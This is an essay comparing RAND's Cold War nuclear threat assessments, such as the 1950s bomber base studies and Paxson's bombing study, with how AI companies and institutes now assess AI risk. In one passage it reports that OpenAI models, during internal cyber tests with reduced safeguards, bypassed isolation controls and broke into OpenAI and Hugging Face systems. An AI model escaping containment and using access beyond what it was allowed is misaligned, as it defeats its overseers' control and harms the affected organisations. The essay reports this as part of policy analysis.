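# How RAND's assumptions shaped Cold War nuclear threat assessment, and what this teaches AI risk analysis

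## RAND and the nuclear threats it was asked to assess

The RAND Corporation is an American non-profit research institute. The US Army Air Forces, forerunner of the Air Force, created it after the Second World War to keep civilian scientists working on military problems, and in the 1950s and 1960s it was the best-known institute analysing nuclear war. Its staff worked out how a Soviet attack might unfold, how many American bombers would survive it, and what would deter Soviet leaders from attacking. This work is called threat assessment, which means judging what harm an opponent or a technology could do, how likely that harm is, and what would prevent it. AI companies, government institutes and think tanks, including RAND, now make the same kind of judgements about artificial intelligence.

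### From aircraft company to independent institute

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, worried that his scientists would return to universities and industry after the war. According to American Heritage's *Scientists At War* (2026), he had thirty million dollars left in his wartime research budget. In October 1945, at a lunch at Hamilton Field air base near San Francisco, he promised ten million of it to Donald Douglas, whose Douglas Aircraft Company would house a group of civilian planners. Douglas was an old hunting friend, and his daughter had married Arnold's son. By March 1946, Project RAND (short for "research and development") was running as a separate division of Douglas Aircraft. *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997), which is among the fullest accounts of RAND's early work, quotes the contract's promise to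 give the Air Force "independent objective analyses."

The arrangement with Douglas lasted two years. The company sold aircraft to the Air Force while housing people who advised the Air Force on aircraft, and its managers came to think this apparent conflict of interest was losing them contracts. RAND's researchers disliked working in a firm built around products. According to RAND's own chronology, the project became an independent non-profit corporation on 14 May 1948. A large interest-free loan from the Ford Foundation helped it put up its own building. The Air Force remained the main client and paid for most of the work up to 1962, and this affected what RAND studied.

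RAND had a staff of 150 by the autumn of 1947 and soon employed more than 200 professionals. People at RAND liked to describe it as a university without students. In the first half of 1949, the engineering departments (missiles, electronics and aircraft) took 62 per cent of the research budget, while mathematics took 12 per cent, social science 11, nuclear physics 9 and economics 6.

Accounts differ on how social scientists came to RAND. The *American Heritage* account credits the mathematician Olaf Helmer, who argued in early 1947 that military problems also needed economists and political scientists, and his superior John Williams, who took up the idea. Hounshell found no direct evidence for Williams's role and concluded that social scientists had belonged to the relevant section from the start. Hounshell thought the real argument was about what the analysis should cover. In December 1946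 Helmer, Williams and several consultants met to discuss how to quantify "military worth", roughly the contribution of a weapon or a plan to winning a war. The Princeton mathematician Samuel Wilks wanted to stay close to hard data, such as the number of weapons, their physical effects and the enemy's countermeasures. He warned that an analysis became less reliable the further it moved from such data. Helmer wanted methods for deciding under uncertainty that took in behaviour and context. The group came down nearer to Helmer, and some of RAND's most distinguished research followed, along with a good deal of work that was far enough from hard data for Wilks's warning to apply.

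RAND differed from a university in its access to secrets. In essays RAND published in 1996 for the fiftieth anniversary of its Air Force project, its managers recalled wide access to the service's operations, technology, intelligence and plans. Access to atomic secrets came more slowly because the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency with a monopoly on atomic research, at first restricted what RAND could see. The commission began working more closely with RAND in 1950 and became the main funder of its nuclear physicists, but the commission's security rules then isolated them from their colleagues at RAND.

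### The terms of the nuclear debate

The Strategic Air Command (SAC) operated the US Air Force's long-range nuclear bombers and, later, its land-based missiles. Many early jet bombers could not reach the Soviet Union from American soil, so SAC planned to use overseas bases, which the Soviet Union could easily attack. Carl Builder, a RAND analyst writing in the anniversary volume, explained that Air Force planners assumed they would have enough warning to launch their bombers first. In effect, they were planning a first strike, a surprise attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces. In its studies of bomber bases, RAND pressed the Air Force to prepare instead for a second strike, which is retaliation by the forces that survive a first strike.

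The argument for a second-strike force rests on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. Bombers that an enemy can destroy on the ground are a poor deterrent and may even tempt the enemy to strike. Bernard Brodie, who later joined RAND, wrote in 1946 that the first step in American security was to guarantee the possibility of retaliation in kind. In a 2008 history of deterrence research written for RAND, Austin Long quotes Brodie's colleague William Kaufmann, who said that deterrence requires a stated intention to defend some interest and a demonstrated ability to defend it or to inflict unacceptable harm on the attacker. Threat assessment also involves judging both intention and ability, but those of an opponent. An analyst can try to count an opponent's bombers, but has to infer what the opponent means to do with them.

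An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) could carry a nuclear warhead between the Soviet Union and the United States. Early designs were too inaccurate to be much use with an ordinary atomic bomb. In February 1954 Bruno Augenstein of RAND, drawing on secret data about the hydrogen bomb, argued that the new warheads would be so powerful and compact that a missile could miss by a wide margin and still destroy its target. Missiles would leave the defender far less time to react than bombers did.

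Figures for Soviet forces came largely from the US intelligence agencies. From 1950, the agencies set out their agreed judgements in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), in which an agency that disagreed could record its dissent. Evidence on the Soviet Union was scanty. According to *Intentions and Capabilities* (Steury, 1996), a CIA collection of declassified estimates, policymakers most wanted comprehensive analysis where usable evidence was thinnest. NIEs deal only with the foreign side and do not directly compare American with foreign capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*.

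RAND made that comparison using systems analysis, which compares whole military systems by cost and effect under stated assumptions about the enemy. The method grew out of wartime operations research, and a British case shows what changed. In 1941 British aircraft were dropping depth charges set to explode a hundred feet down, because a U-boat that saw an aircraft coming could usually dive that far. They damaged few submarines. The physicist P.M.S. Blackett and his colleagues studied the combat data and noticed that pilots could not locate U-boats that had dived so deep, and nearly always missed them. Pilots could still hit the boats they had surprised, which were at about twenty-five feet. Blackett's group recommended the shallower setting, and the attacks became so much more effective that captured German crews suspected a new explosive.

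No war between two nuclear powers had been fought, so RAND's analysts had to assume much of what Blackett had been able to look up in data from real attacks, including how much warning there would be and how the enemy would fight. They also had to decide what the calculation should maximise, a difficulty they called the specification problem.

RAND's first large study, led by the applied mathematician Edwin Paxson, went badly. It examined more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs to find the best way to bomb the Soviet Union. The study assumed a single-strike campaign and looked for the most damage per dollar. It favoured a large fleet of cheap bombers of Second World War type, which Air Force pilots hated. Paxson's team had also ignored how little fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, the United States possessed. After a second broad study, on air defence, also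 disappointed in 1951, RAND turned to narrower questions, such as where to base bombers, and did much better. Hounshell warns that judging all of RAND by the famous base study is like describing an elephant from its tail.

### From the first Soviet bomb to the Cuban missile crisis

RAND did its best-known nuclear work in the thirteen years between these two events.

- 1949: The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb, years before anyone in the US military had predicted it.
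- 1950: President Truman decides to pursue the hydrogen bomb. The Korean War begins.
- 1951: The Air Force asks RAND to help choose overseas bases for its bombers.
- 1954: Augenstein's report and a government committee under the mathematician John von Neumann both recommend building an ICBM. The Air Force starts its programme the next year.
- 1955–58: American officials fear a "bomber gap", a Soviet lead in long-range bombers. The dates are Steury's.
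- 1957: The Soviet Union launches Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Fear of a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in ICBMs that turned out not to exist, lasts until 1961.
- 1961: President Kennedy takes office, and RAND analysts move into the Defense Department and the National Security Council. Corona satellites are by now photographing Soviet territory.
- 1962: In September the intelligence agencies issue a special estimate arguing against the likelihood of Soviet offensive missiles in Cuba. In October American reconnaissance finds them there.

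In the 1970s the Soviet Union reached nuclear parity with the United States, and in 1976 a group called Team B wrote an alternative to the U.S. intelligence agencies' view of Soviet aims.

Sputnik did not surprise RAND. It had concluded in its first report, in May 1946, that engineers could put a satellite into orbit with existing technology. In 1947 James Lipp, who ran RAND's missile work, asked readers to imagine the "consternation and admiration" in America if another country did it first.

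### Inflation, blind spots and hindsight

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger or more certain than the available evidence supports. Some writers use the term more narrowly. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, reserves it for deliberate exaggeration, as distinct from honest misjudgement and from "threat emphasis", where the speaker sincerely believes the danger is huge. Her opening example is from 1947, when Truman wanted a public tired of war to fund aid to Greece and Turkey. Senator Arthur Vandenberg purportedly advised him to "scare the hell out of the American people", and Dean Acheson, later Secretary of State, acknowledged that the rhetoric had sometimes had to be "clearer than truth".

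Rosenberg grants that deliberate inflation and sincere emphasis are hard to tell apart without knowing what the speaker intended, and few people leave behind admissions of intent. This is a good reason to prefer the broader definition when studying an institution's methods. An analyst can sincerely believe a forecast and still state as fact what the evidence supports only as a possibility.

A blind spot is a danger that an institution could have examined at the time but didn't because of its methods, client or beliefs. Any missed danger looks obvious in hindsight, so it is fair to judge analysts only on what they could have known then.

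The Cuban estimate of September 1962 was wrong, but the error was not a blind spot, because Sherman Kent, the official responsible for the estimate, and his colleagues had considered the possibility of missiles in Cuba and argued against it. The CIA's collection *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* ranks the estimate among the worst blunders in the history of American intelligence. Paxson's neglect of fissile material comes closer to a blind spot. His team may have been unable to learn the size of the American stockpile because of the Atomic Energy Commission's restrictions, but it could have treated the number of bombs as an unknown and checked how far its recommendation depended on it.

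Long writes that the American record in estimating threats is mixed mostly because the task is incredibly difficult, not because the analysts were incompetent. This is probably right about many individual errors, but it is less persuasive where the errors all lean the same way, or where a forecaster with almost no evidence gave a confident figure instead of a wide range.

### Who assesses AI now

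Unlike RAND, which assessed a foreign state, AI companies assess their own products by testing their models and publishing reports on the results. Governments have set up institutes with their own risk-assessment teams, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers in their reports and these government teams now consider it a credible concern that terrorists could use AI to carry out a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. Independent evaluators such as METR, which specialises in testing how AI systems behave when they act on their own, work alongside both the companies and the government teams.

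Think tanks do some of this testing and much of the policy analysis. For example, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, examines how California is carrying out its law on the most advanced AI models. In November 2025, RAND announced that it was merging its centres on technology and security policy and on biological threats into a Center on AI, Security, and Technology. The new centre runs *Canary*, a joint project with METR to evaluate the risks of new AI systems before release. RAND also still uses games. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) reports on 26 games in which players had to cope with economic disruption caused by advanced AI.

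These groups are in contact with one another. Participants in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with officials from the British and Korean institutes and researchers from several think tanks.

An AI company has much better access to what it is assessing than RAND had. RAND's analysts could not inspect Soviet forces or run repeated trials of a Soviet attack. A company can run its model thousands of times and investigate when something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes one such investigation. During internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

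But the company holding this evidence also sells the model. RAND studied American forces too, including how individual bomber bases were protected, but it did not make their weapons. It had left the aircraft maker that housed it partly because of the apparent conflict of interest. OpenAI itself now asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that those institutions can evaluate models before release.

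## Who pays for the analysis and which dangers it covers

A client affects a threat assessment before anyone does a calculation. It chooses the question, often supplies the data, and can act on some answers more easily than others. For example, the Army Air Forces commissioned RAND's 1946 satellite report in a hurry because, as Hounshell explains, they did not want the Navy to outflank them. RAND's technical answer was right, but it studied satellites that spring because of a rivalry between two American services, which affected the choice of topic without anyone distorting its findings.

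### The Air Force contract

The contract paid for a continuing programme of research, so RAND did not have to get approval for each report. In its anniversary volume, RAND (1996) wrote that its founders believed it would produce invaluable results if the Air Force gave it ready access and "maximum freedom to set and pursue research goals". In the same book, RAND's chairman, Donald Rumsfeld, and its president, Jim Thomson, called the relationship a "partnership of trust". The book is weak evidence of independence because RAND wrote it to celebrate itself, and a quarrel in 1962 offers better evidence.

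Congress was pressing the Air Force to spend less on consultants, and the Secretary of the Air Force, Eugene Zuckert, tried to rein RAND in. According to the papers Hounshell quotes, RAND's president, Frank Collbohm, replied that the Air Force could either give RAND what it wanted or close it down immediately. Zuckert's deputy, after listening to Collbohm for over an hour, accepted the old terms "with a gun at our head". The dispute was about the contract, not a research finding, but it shows that the Air Force needed RAND nearly as much as RAND needed the money.

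RAND's specific client within the Air Force also mattered. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) names a planning office at Air Force headquarters as the monitor of the contract, and says that the report's views are not official Air Force policy. SAC was one command within the service, so RAND could displease it without displeasing everyone who paid for its work.

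RAND found it harder to avoid relying on its client's data. Its figures for Soviet strength included those of the Directorate of Intelligence. In *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), RAND's analysts wrote that they had credited the enemy with at most the capabilities in the intelligence estimates, and generally with considerably fewer. This was a sensible guard against alarmism, but it worked only if the estimates were roughly right, because a figure below a wildly high estimate can still be too high.

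### How a question about bases became a question about survival

In the summer of 1951, RAND began work on questions from the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters staff. Charles Hitch, head of RAND's economics division, gave one of them to Albert Wohlstetter, a recent recruit who had been working on mathematical logic. The question was how to base the Strategic Air Command.

An analyst could have treated the choice of bases as a problem of distance and cost, taking SAC's war plan as given and looking for the cheapest set of sites. A base near the Soviet Union saves fuel and refuelling, while a base near home is easier to supply.

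Wohlstetter's team questioned the plan. An early sign of this is a 1952 RAND note, *A Little Answer and Some Big Questions for the Target Systems Analysis*. A group working on target selection had asked for a list of SAC's existing and planned overseas bases. The note supplied the list but warned that it was unlikely to be the best one, and that planners might shorten it by dropping some of the vulnerable bases.

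In their full study, Wohlstetter and colleagues compared the distances from each base to its targets, to good entry points into Soviet defences, to its source of supply, and to the places from which the enemy could attack it. Moving a base closer to the Soviet Union shortens the flight for American bombers, but also for Soviet bombers attacking the base. The team therefore counted the aircraft SAC would probably lose on the ground as part of the cost of a base system, along with fuel, supply and losses to enemy fighters. By this accounting, a system that was cheap in peacetime could be very expensive in war. The team was now asking how many bombers would survive to retaliate, and the overseas bases did badly on that measure.

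SAC's commander, General Curtis LeMay, saw little value in this work. The political scientist Chalmers Johnson, a RAND consultant for a few years from 1967, wrote in a review published by ZNetwork that LeMay had long favoured striking first and claimed not to care about losing the bombers because newer ones could replace them. Wohlstetter had to bypass LeMay and go to the Air Force chief of staff. His team gave about 92 briefings to senior officers in Washington in late 1952 and 1953, and by October 1953 the Air Force had accepted most of the recommendations.

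The chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, was receptive to the study, since RAND recorded that it had sped up the work in 1952 at his request. The finding embarrassed SAC, but it was useful to headquarters because it identified a weakness that the Air Force could repair with its own money and under its own command.

### The size of the force, and whether RAND served the Air Force

By 1956 the analysts had extended the work to the missile threat and examined in more detail how to protect bombers in the United States. They recommended about fifty measures, including better warning, faster take-off and shelters for aircraft. These would cost about 5 per cent of what the Air Force already planned to spend on SAC and its defence, and the first commitments came to less than $60 million. RAND said it had not tried to find the best size for SAC's budget or force, and so had "nothing to contribute"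 on whether the country needed more or fewer B-52s, the new long-range bomber.

RAND had good reasons for this limit. Its advice to spend 5 per cent on protection held at every force size it had examined, so the analysts did not need to settle the larger argument first. RAND had also learned from Edwin Paxson's bombing study, which had tried to optimise everything at once and failed. But the limit was convenient too, because the Air Force could accept the whole programme without giving up any aircraft.

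RAND argued in the report that matching the Soviet Union plane for plane was irrelevant to deterrence, because one atomic bomb from an obsolete bomber could destroy a great many modern jets on the ground. If only surviving bombers deter, someone should work out how many survivors are enough. The report could not do this because it took the size of the force as given. For the same reason, it could not show whether a larger force would make the Soviet Union build more weapons in reply.

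Wohlstetter similarly limited the scope of his analysis of overseas bases. In 1960 he answered an Air Force general in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*. He called the bases indispensable and explained that his paper examined only their support for the deterrent force, not their political and economic roles.

Declared limits like these are less dangerous than unnoticed ones because another analyst can see what is missing. But someone still has to pay for the missing study, and the Air Force had no obvious reason to commission one that might recommend fewer bombers.

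Johnson made a broader charge against RAND in ZNetwork, predicting that history would see it as "a handmaiden of the government", always very cautious about speaking truth to power. He was reviewing Alex Abella's history of RAND, and quoted Abella as finding virtually no debate there about the nature of the Soviet Union or the policy of containing it. Johnson also wrote that Collbohm, whom he called "always loyal to the Air Force", fired Wohlstetter in 1963. Wohlstetter's ideas had conflicted with the Air Force's, although Johnson attributed the firing partly to pique and to a colleague's resentment.

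The base studies count against the charge that RAND wrote to please the Air Force. Besides opposing LeMay, RAND rejected pre-emptive attack as a substitute for protecting the bombers, because it thought an American government could not decide to attack quickly or secretly enough. It also criticised war games "played at the highest levels" as misleading, because their designers assumed a fixed amount of warning when a sensible enemy would try to reduce it.

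Johnson partly conceded the point. He praised RAND's "unbiased, unblinking analyses" of carefully limited technical problems, but called its advice on war and peace, arms races and the protection of civilians "abysmal". If he meant that RAND trimmed its findings to suit its client, he was wrong on the evidence of the base studies, in which RAND told the Air Force that its bombers were in the wrong places and badly protected. He had a much better case about the scope of the analysis, because RAND left the Air Force to decide how many bombers to have.

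### Three AI companies and their lists of risks

AI companies set the limits of their own risk analysis in safety frameworks. These published policies state which severe risks a company tracks, how it tests for them and what it does at each level of risk. Each risk category should be based on a threat model, a stated chain of steps by which a system could cause serious harm. The same company pays for the analysis, carries it out and builds the system being analyzed.

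OpenAI's original framework, from late 2023, tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting autonomously. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), cut the list to three. The table compares this second version with version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) and version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026).

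| Risk | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes, with nuclear and radiological | Yes, with a separate threshold for novel weapons |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | No separate threshold |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that evades or sabotages human control | Research only | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasion and manipulation | No | Yes | No |

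The lists overlap on weapons and AI research and differ most on persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through the Model Spec (its document on how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The same revision introduced five criteria for tracking a risk. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A slow change in what millions of people believe would not easily meet several of these criteria.

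*Fortune* (2025) reported that some experts praised the clearer categories, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, were worried. It also noted that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". When persuasion was still on the list of risks, a model could in principle fail that test by being too persuasive. Rules for users and investigations of misuse mostly take effect after release.

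Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added a critical capability level, its term for a threshold of danger, for "harmful manipulation". Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. A company representative told Axios that Google had built new tests with human participants.

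Google DeepMind (2026) later explained how such a test runs. Researchers measure each participant's attitude to a subject, then randomly assign people to a group without AI or to one of two groups that talk to a model, with explicit steering in only one of them. They then measure attitudes again and check whether behaviour has changed too. The effect is therefore measurable, at least over a short experiment. It is much less clear whether the result predicts what a model would do to an electorate over a year, and Google calls the new level "exploratory". It kept the category when it revised the framework in April 2026.

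Anthropic has no persuasion threshold, and leaves such harms to its rules for users and its research on social effects. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (October 2026) disclosed that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used its model Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The company gathered its scattered rules against this into a new section on deceptive campaigns. The cases show that propagandists want to use Claude, but not how much uplift it gives them, meaning the extra ability to do harm compared with other available tools. A test before release would try to measure that uplift.

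All three companies sell general-purpose models that talk to the public, so their commercial interests are much the same. Yet two left persuasion out of their frameworks and one included it, so commercial interest alone can't explain the choice. The companies' differing ideas of what belongs in a framework probably matter too.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

A framework also commits a company to act when a risk appears. In 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0 of its framework, in February 2026.

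One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that it had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were out before such studies finished. Anthropic also pointed to a political climate hostile to regulation and to the need for safeguards that no company could build alone. On safeguards, it cited a RAND report that described the highest level of security against model theft as "currently not possible".

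The policy rests on a collective-action argument. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The company was blunter in the press. Firstpost reported a statement citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, and Semafor relayed an executive's remark that unilateral commitments made no sense with competitors "blazing ahead". The argument is serious, but it would justify almost any relaxation of the policy as long as one rival is less careful. Anthropic also acknowledged in the policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

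In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and in November it did. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), had just written in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Anthropic acted willingly, but a halt to general release is narrower than its old promise, which also covered development, and a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses.

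### What a weapons buyer and a model seller gain

The Air Force bought weapons, and a large Soviet threat was an argument for buying more. An AI company sells the product it assesses. If it finds little danger, it can release the product sooner and spend less on safeguards, which suggests that its errors should lean towards understating the risk. But a frightening report can also help the company advertise its product as powerful.

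OpenAI's handling of its Astra model tests these expectations. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. On 1 September, it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*. Given suitable tools and access, the model could find new security holes in many strongly defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating.

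A company that wanted only to play down the danger would not have volunteered this. But OpenAI also used the August announcement to tell potential customers about significant advances in coding, so the rating alone doesn't show whether the company was being candid or promoting its product. Its sacrifices are better evidence of its motives. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published between the two announcements, reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of the amount being monitored, and it promised to revise the Preparedness Framework.

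These are real sacrifices, and a company could boast about a model without making them. But they came after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, when doing nothing would also have hurt the company. OpenAI's commitment to the analysis itself was in dispute that same month. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks, which OpenAI denied.

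The RAND case suggests that a funder's response to a finding depends on the remedy as well as the size of the threat. The base studies described a grave danger, which should have suited a weapons buyer, but SAC disliked them partly because the remedy was shelters, warning and spare airfields. The remedies for a cyber danger are safeguards and restricted access, which are expensive for an AI company but leave most of its product intact. A finding that ordinary conversation with a model was dangerously persuasive would be harder for the company to accept. This may be one reason companies so easily leave persuasion to other policies, though Google's decision to track it suggests this explanation shouldn't be given too much weight.

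### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute object to the whole arrangement. They argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations are setting society's risk thresholds for it. A risk threshold is the level of danger above which someone must act.

Khlaaf and West's model for setting limits on risk is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and then on commercial nuclear power. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. In his view, technical experts in a democracy estimate the harm, and public institutions decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and West contend that AI developers now do both, and that they use an arms race and speculative talk of human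 extinction to justify looser standards, particularly for military AI.

Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises regular reports giving its reasoning on whether the risks of its models "are justified by their corresponding benefits to the world". Starr wanted public institutions, not companies, to make that judgement. Anthropic's thresholds are also quite unlike his. One applies when a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year. A citizen would struggle to say how much danger that represents. A review titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* concluded that Google DeepMind, too, still relied on its own judgement with limited outside accountability.

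The charge that companies are taking this power from democratic institutions is weaker. Anthropic says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether the arguments are good enough. The historical contrast also makes the Cold War look more democratic than it was. Starr's limit was for civilian power stations, but the public had no say in what RAND told the Air Force about nuclear attack, and the 1956 report carried a notice forbidding anyone to quote it without permission.

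Think tanks could provide some of the missing independence, depending on who pays them. RAND's present AI work does not depend on a single military client. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed forecasts of when AI will do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology started the project itself and paid for it from operating income and philanthropic gifts and grants. It publishes a list of its donors and states that clients, donors and grantors do not influence findings or recommendations.

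This arrangement is freer than the one in 1951, when the Air Staff supplied both the questions and the money. But the assurance covers only findings, and the base studies show that a client can greatly influence research without changing its findings. A donor who supports a centre on AI risk has already influenced which subjects get staff and time, though that isn't evidence that donors have distorted RAND's work.

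Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They also disclose that GPT 5.1 (OpenAI), Gemini 3 Pro (Google) and Claude 4.5 Opus (Anthropic) drafted most of their report, while human researchers directed, checked and revised the text.

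## How RAND calculated the danger of a surprise attack

RAND studied the bombers mainly through systems analysis. The analysts set an objective, such as destroying a certain share of Soviet industry. They listed alternative ways of reaching it, estimated what each would cost, and chose a measure of effectiveness. Then they assumed an enemy with a given number of bombers and bombs, tested each alternative against it, and recommended one.

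According to Invention & Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World*, Edwin Paxson used the term "systems analysis" for studying the whole complex of activities around a military operation. His 1950 comparison of bombers showed how much could go wrong at the first step. Hounshell writes that the team finished the work under pressure, just after Americans learned that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

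Paxson looked for the most damage per dollar in a single strike, and this criterion largely determined the answer. To use invented numbers, if a cheap bomber costs $1 million and has a 30 per cent chance of reaching its target, and a fast one costs $4 million and has an 80 per cent chance, then $4 million buys either four cheap bombers, which deliver 1.2 bombs on average, or one fast bomber, which delivers 0.8. The enemy shoots down the rest, but the criterion still favours the cheap bomber because it delivers more bombs for the same money.

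If the country instead owns only a hundred bombs, cheap bombers would deliver thirty of them and lose seventy crews, while fast bombers would deliver eighty and lose twenty. The aircraft are the same, but the limit is now bombs rather than money, so the fast bombers become the better choice. This is why it mattered so much that Paxson's team had ignored the shortage of fissile material.

An outsider can catch such a mistake only if the analysts state their assumptions. In March 1951 RAND circulated a paper setting out the main assumptions of its air defence study and invited the Air Force to scrutinise them (RAND, 1951). An officer could then challenge an assumption without redoing the calculations.

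### Four ways to base the bombers

In the base study the Air Staff had requested, Wohlstetter and colleagues started from the force planned for 1956. It would have about 1,600 B-47 medium bombers, including a reconnaissance version, some 300 older and larger B-36s, and about one wing of new B-52s. In peacetime, most would be kept at 30 bases in the United States. When war began, nearly all the medium bombers would move to a network of about 70 bases abroad. Roughly half were operating bases, where bombers would stay between missions, and the others were staging bases, where they would only stop on the way.

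A B-47 could fly 1,750 nautical miles to a target and back without refuelling, but Soviet industrial targets were 3,300 to more than 6,000 nautical miles from the American bases. The team compared four ways of closing the gap.

| System | Where bombers stay in wartime | How they reach their targets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced overseas bases | Near the Soviet Union | Short flights | Soviet bombers can reach the bases with little warning |
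| Intermediate overseas bases | Abroad, but farther back | Longer flights with more refuelling | Higher cost, and bombers still exposed |
| Air refuelling | United States | Tanker aircraft refuel them in flight | Very high cost |
| Ground refuelling | United States | Short stops at overseas bases, with some help from tankers | Bombers exposed for a few hours at a time |

The team's main comparison was of what it would cost to destroy the same Soviet industrial targets with each system while Soviet bombers were attacking its bases. The team considered two levels of attack. In the lower one, the Soviet Union committed 200 bombers and 30 bombs of 100 kilotons each (a kiloton equals a thousand tons of TNT) to destroying SAC, and in the higher one it committed 400 bombers and 120 bombs.

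Air refuelling let the bombers operate from home bases, but each further increase in range required more tankers and added less distance. The team estimated that a B-47 system cost three times as much at a radius of 3,600 nautical miles as at 1,750, five times as much at 4,200 and ten times as much at 5,200. Adding a ground refuelling base raised the three-year cost of a B-47 wing by only about 15 per cent. For a summer campaign against 80 per cent of the industrial targets, air refuelling cost 3.2 times as much as ground refuelling.

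Operating bombers from bases abroad avoided most of the cost of tankers, but an attack would destroy bombers on the ground. In the United States, crews could fly their aircraft away if the warning came in time. The team estimated that a mass strike with 120 bombs would destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers with the defences planned for 1956, but less than 20 per cent if every base had adequate warning. Crews abroad would rarely have time to leave. About five-sixths of the overseas bases were within a hundred miles of the sea, where radar cover was poor and submarines could launch attacks. Building more bases didn't solve the problem, because the Soviet Union could build more bombs to attack them.

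A refuelling base offered the enemy much less to destroy. A bomber would land near Soviet territory, take on fuel that the Air Force had stored there, and leave after two or three hours. An empty base, with its runway and well-protected fuel tanks, was a poor target for an atomic bomb. The Air Force could also use feints and dummy B-47s to make it hard for Soviet planners to guess when bombers would be there. Since the bases were spread around the Soviet Union, bombers could approach from the south under cover of darkness, so Soviet fighters could not all gather in the north.

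RAND calculated that ground refuelling was the cheapest option. Against the lower Soviet attack, the advanced overseas bases cost more than ground refuelling but less than air refuelling. Against the higher attack, they cost as much as air refuelling. The intermediate bases did worst because they combined long flights with exposed bombers. The ground-refuelled system was much less sensitive to the size of the attack.

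Wohlstetter's team did not know how many bombs the Soviet Union would use against SAC, so it looked for a basing plan that would do well whether the Soviets used few bombs or many. The team counted how many bombers would survive, whereas Paxson had counted damage per dollar. By the team's measure, money spent on aircraft that would be destroyed on the ground was wasted.

The team acknowledged that most of the campaigns it analyzed used one set of targets, Soviet industry, and only the bombers already planned. Overseas operating bases had an advantage in attacking supply lines, where the targets would change quickly. These bases would also look better if Soviet power to deliver atomic bombs "should turn out to be much smaller than is expected". The recommendation therefore depended on Soviet capability, although the team had tested it over a fourfold range in the number of Soviet bombs.

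### A Soviet attack in 1961

Two years later, RAND analyzed attacks on the force planned for 1960 and 1961, when SAC would have 55 bases in the United States. In one, about 500 heavy bombers (turboprop Bears and jet-powered Bisons) carried one-megaton bombs, each equivalent to a million tons of TNT.

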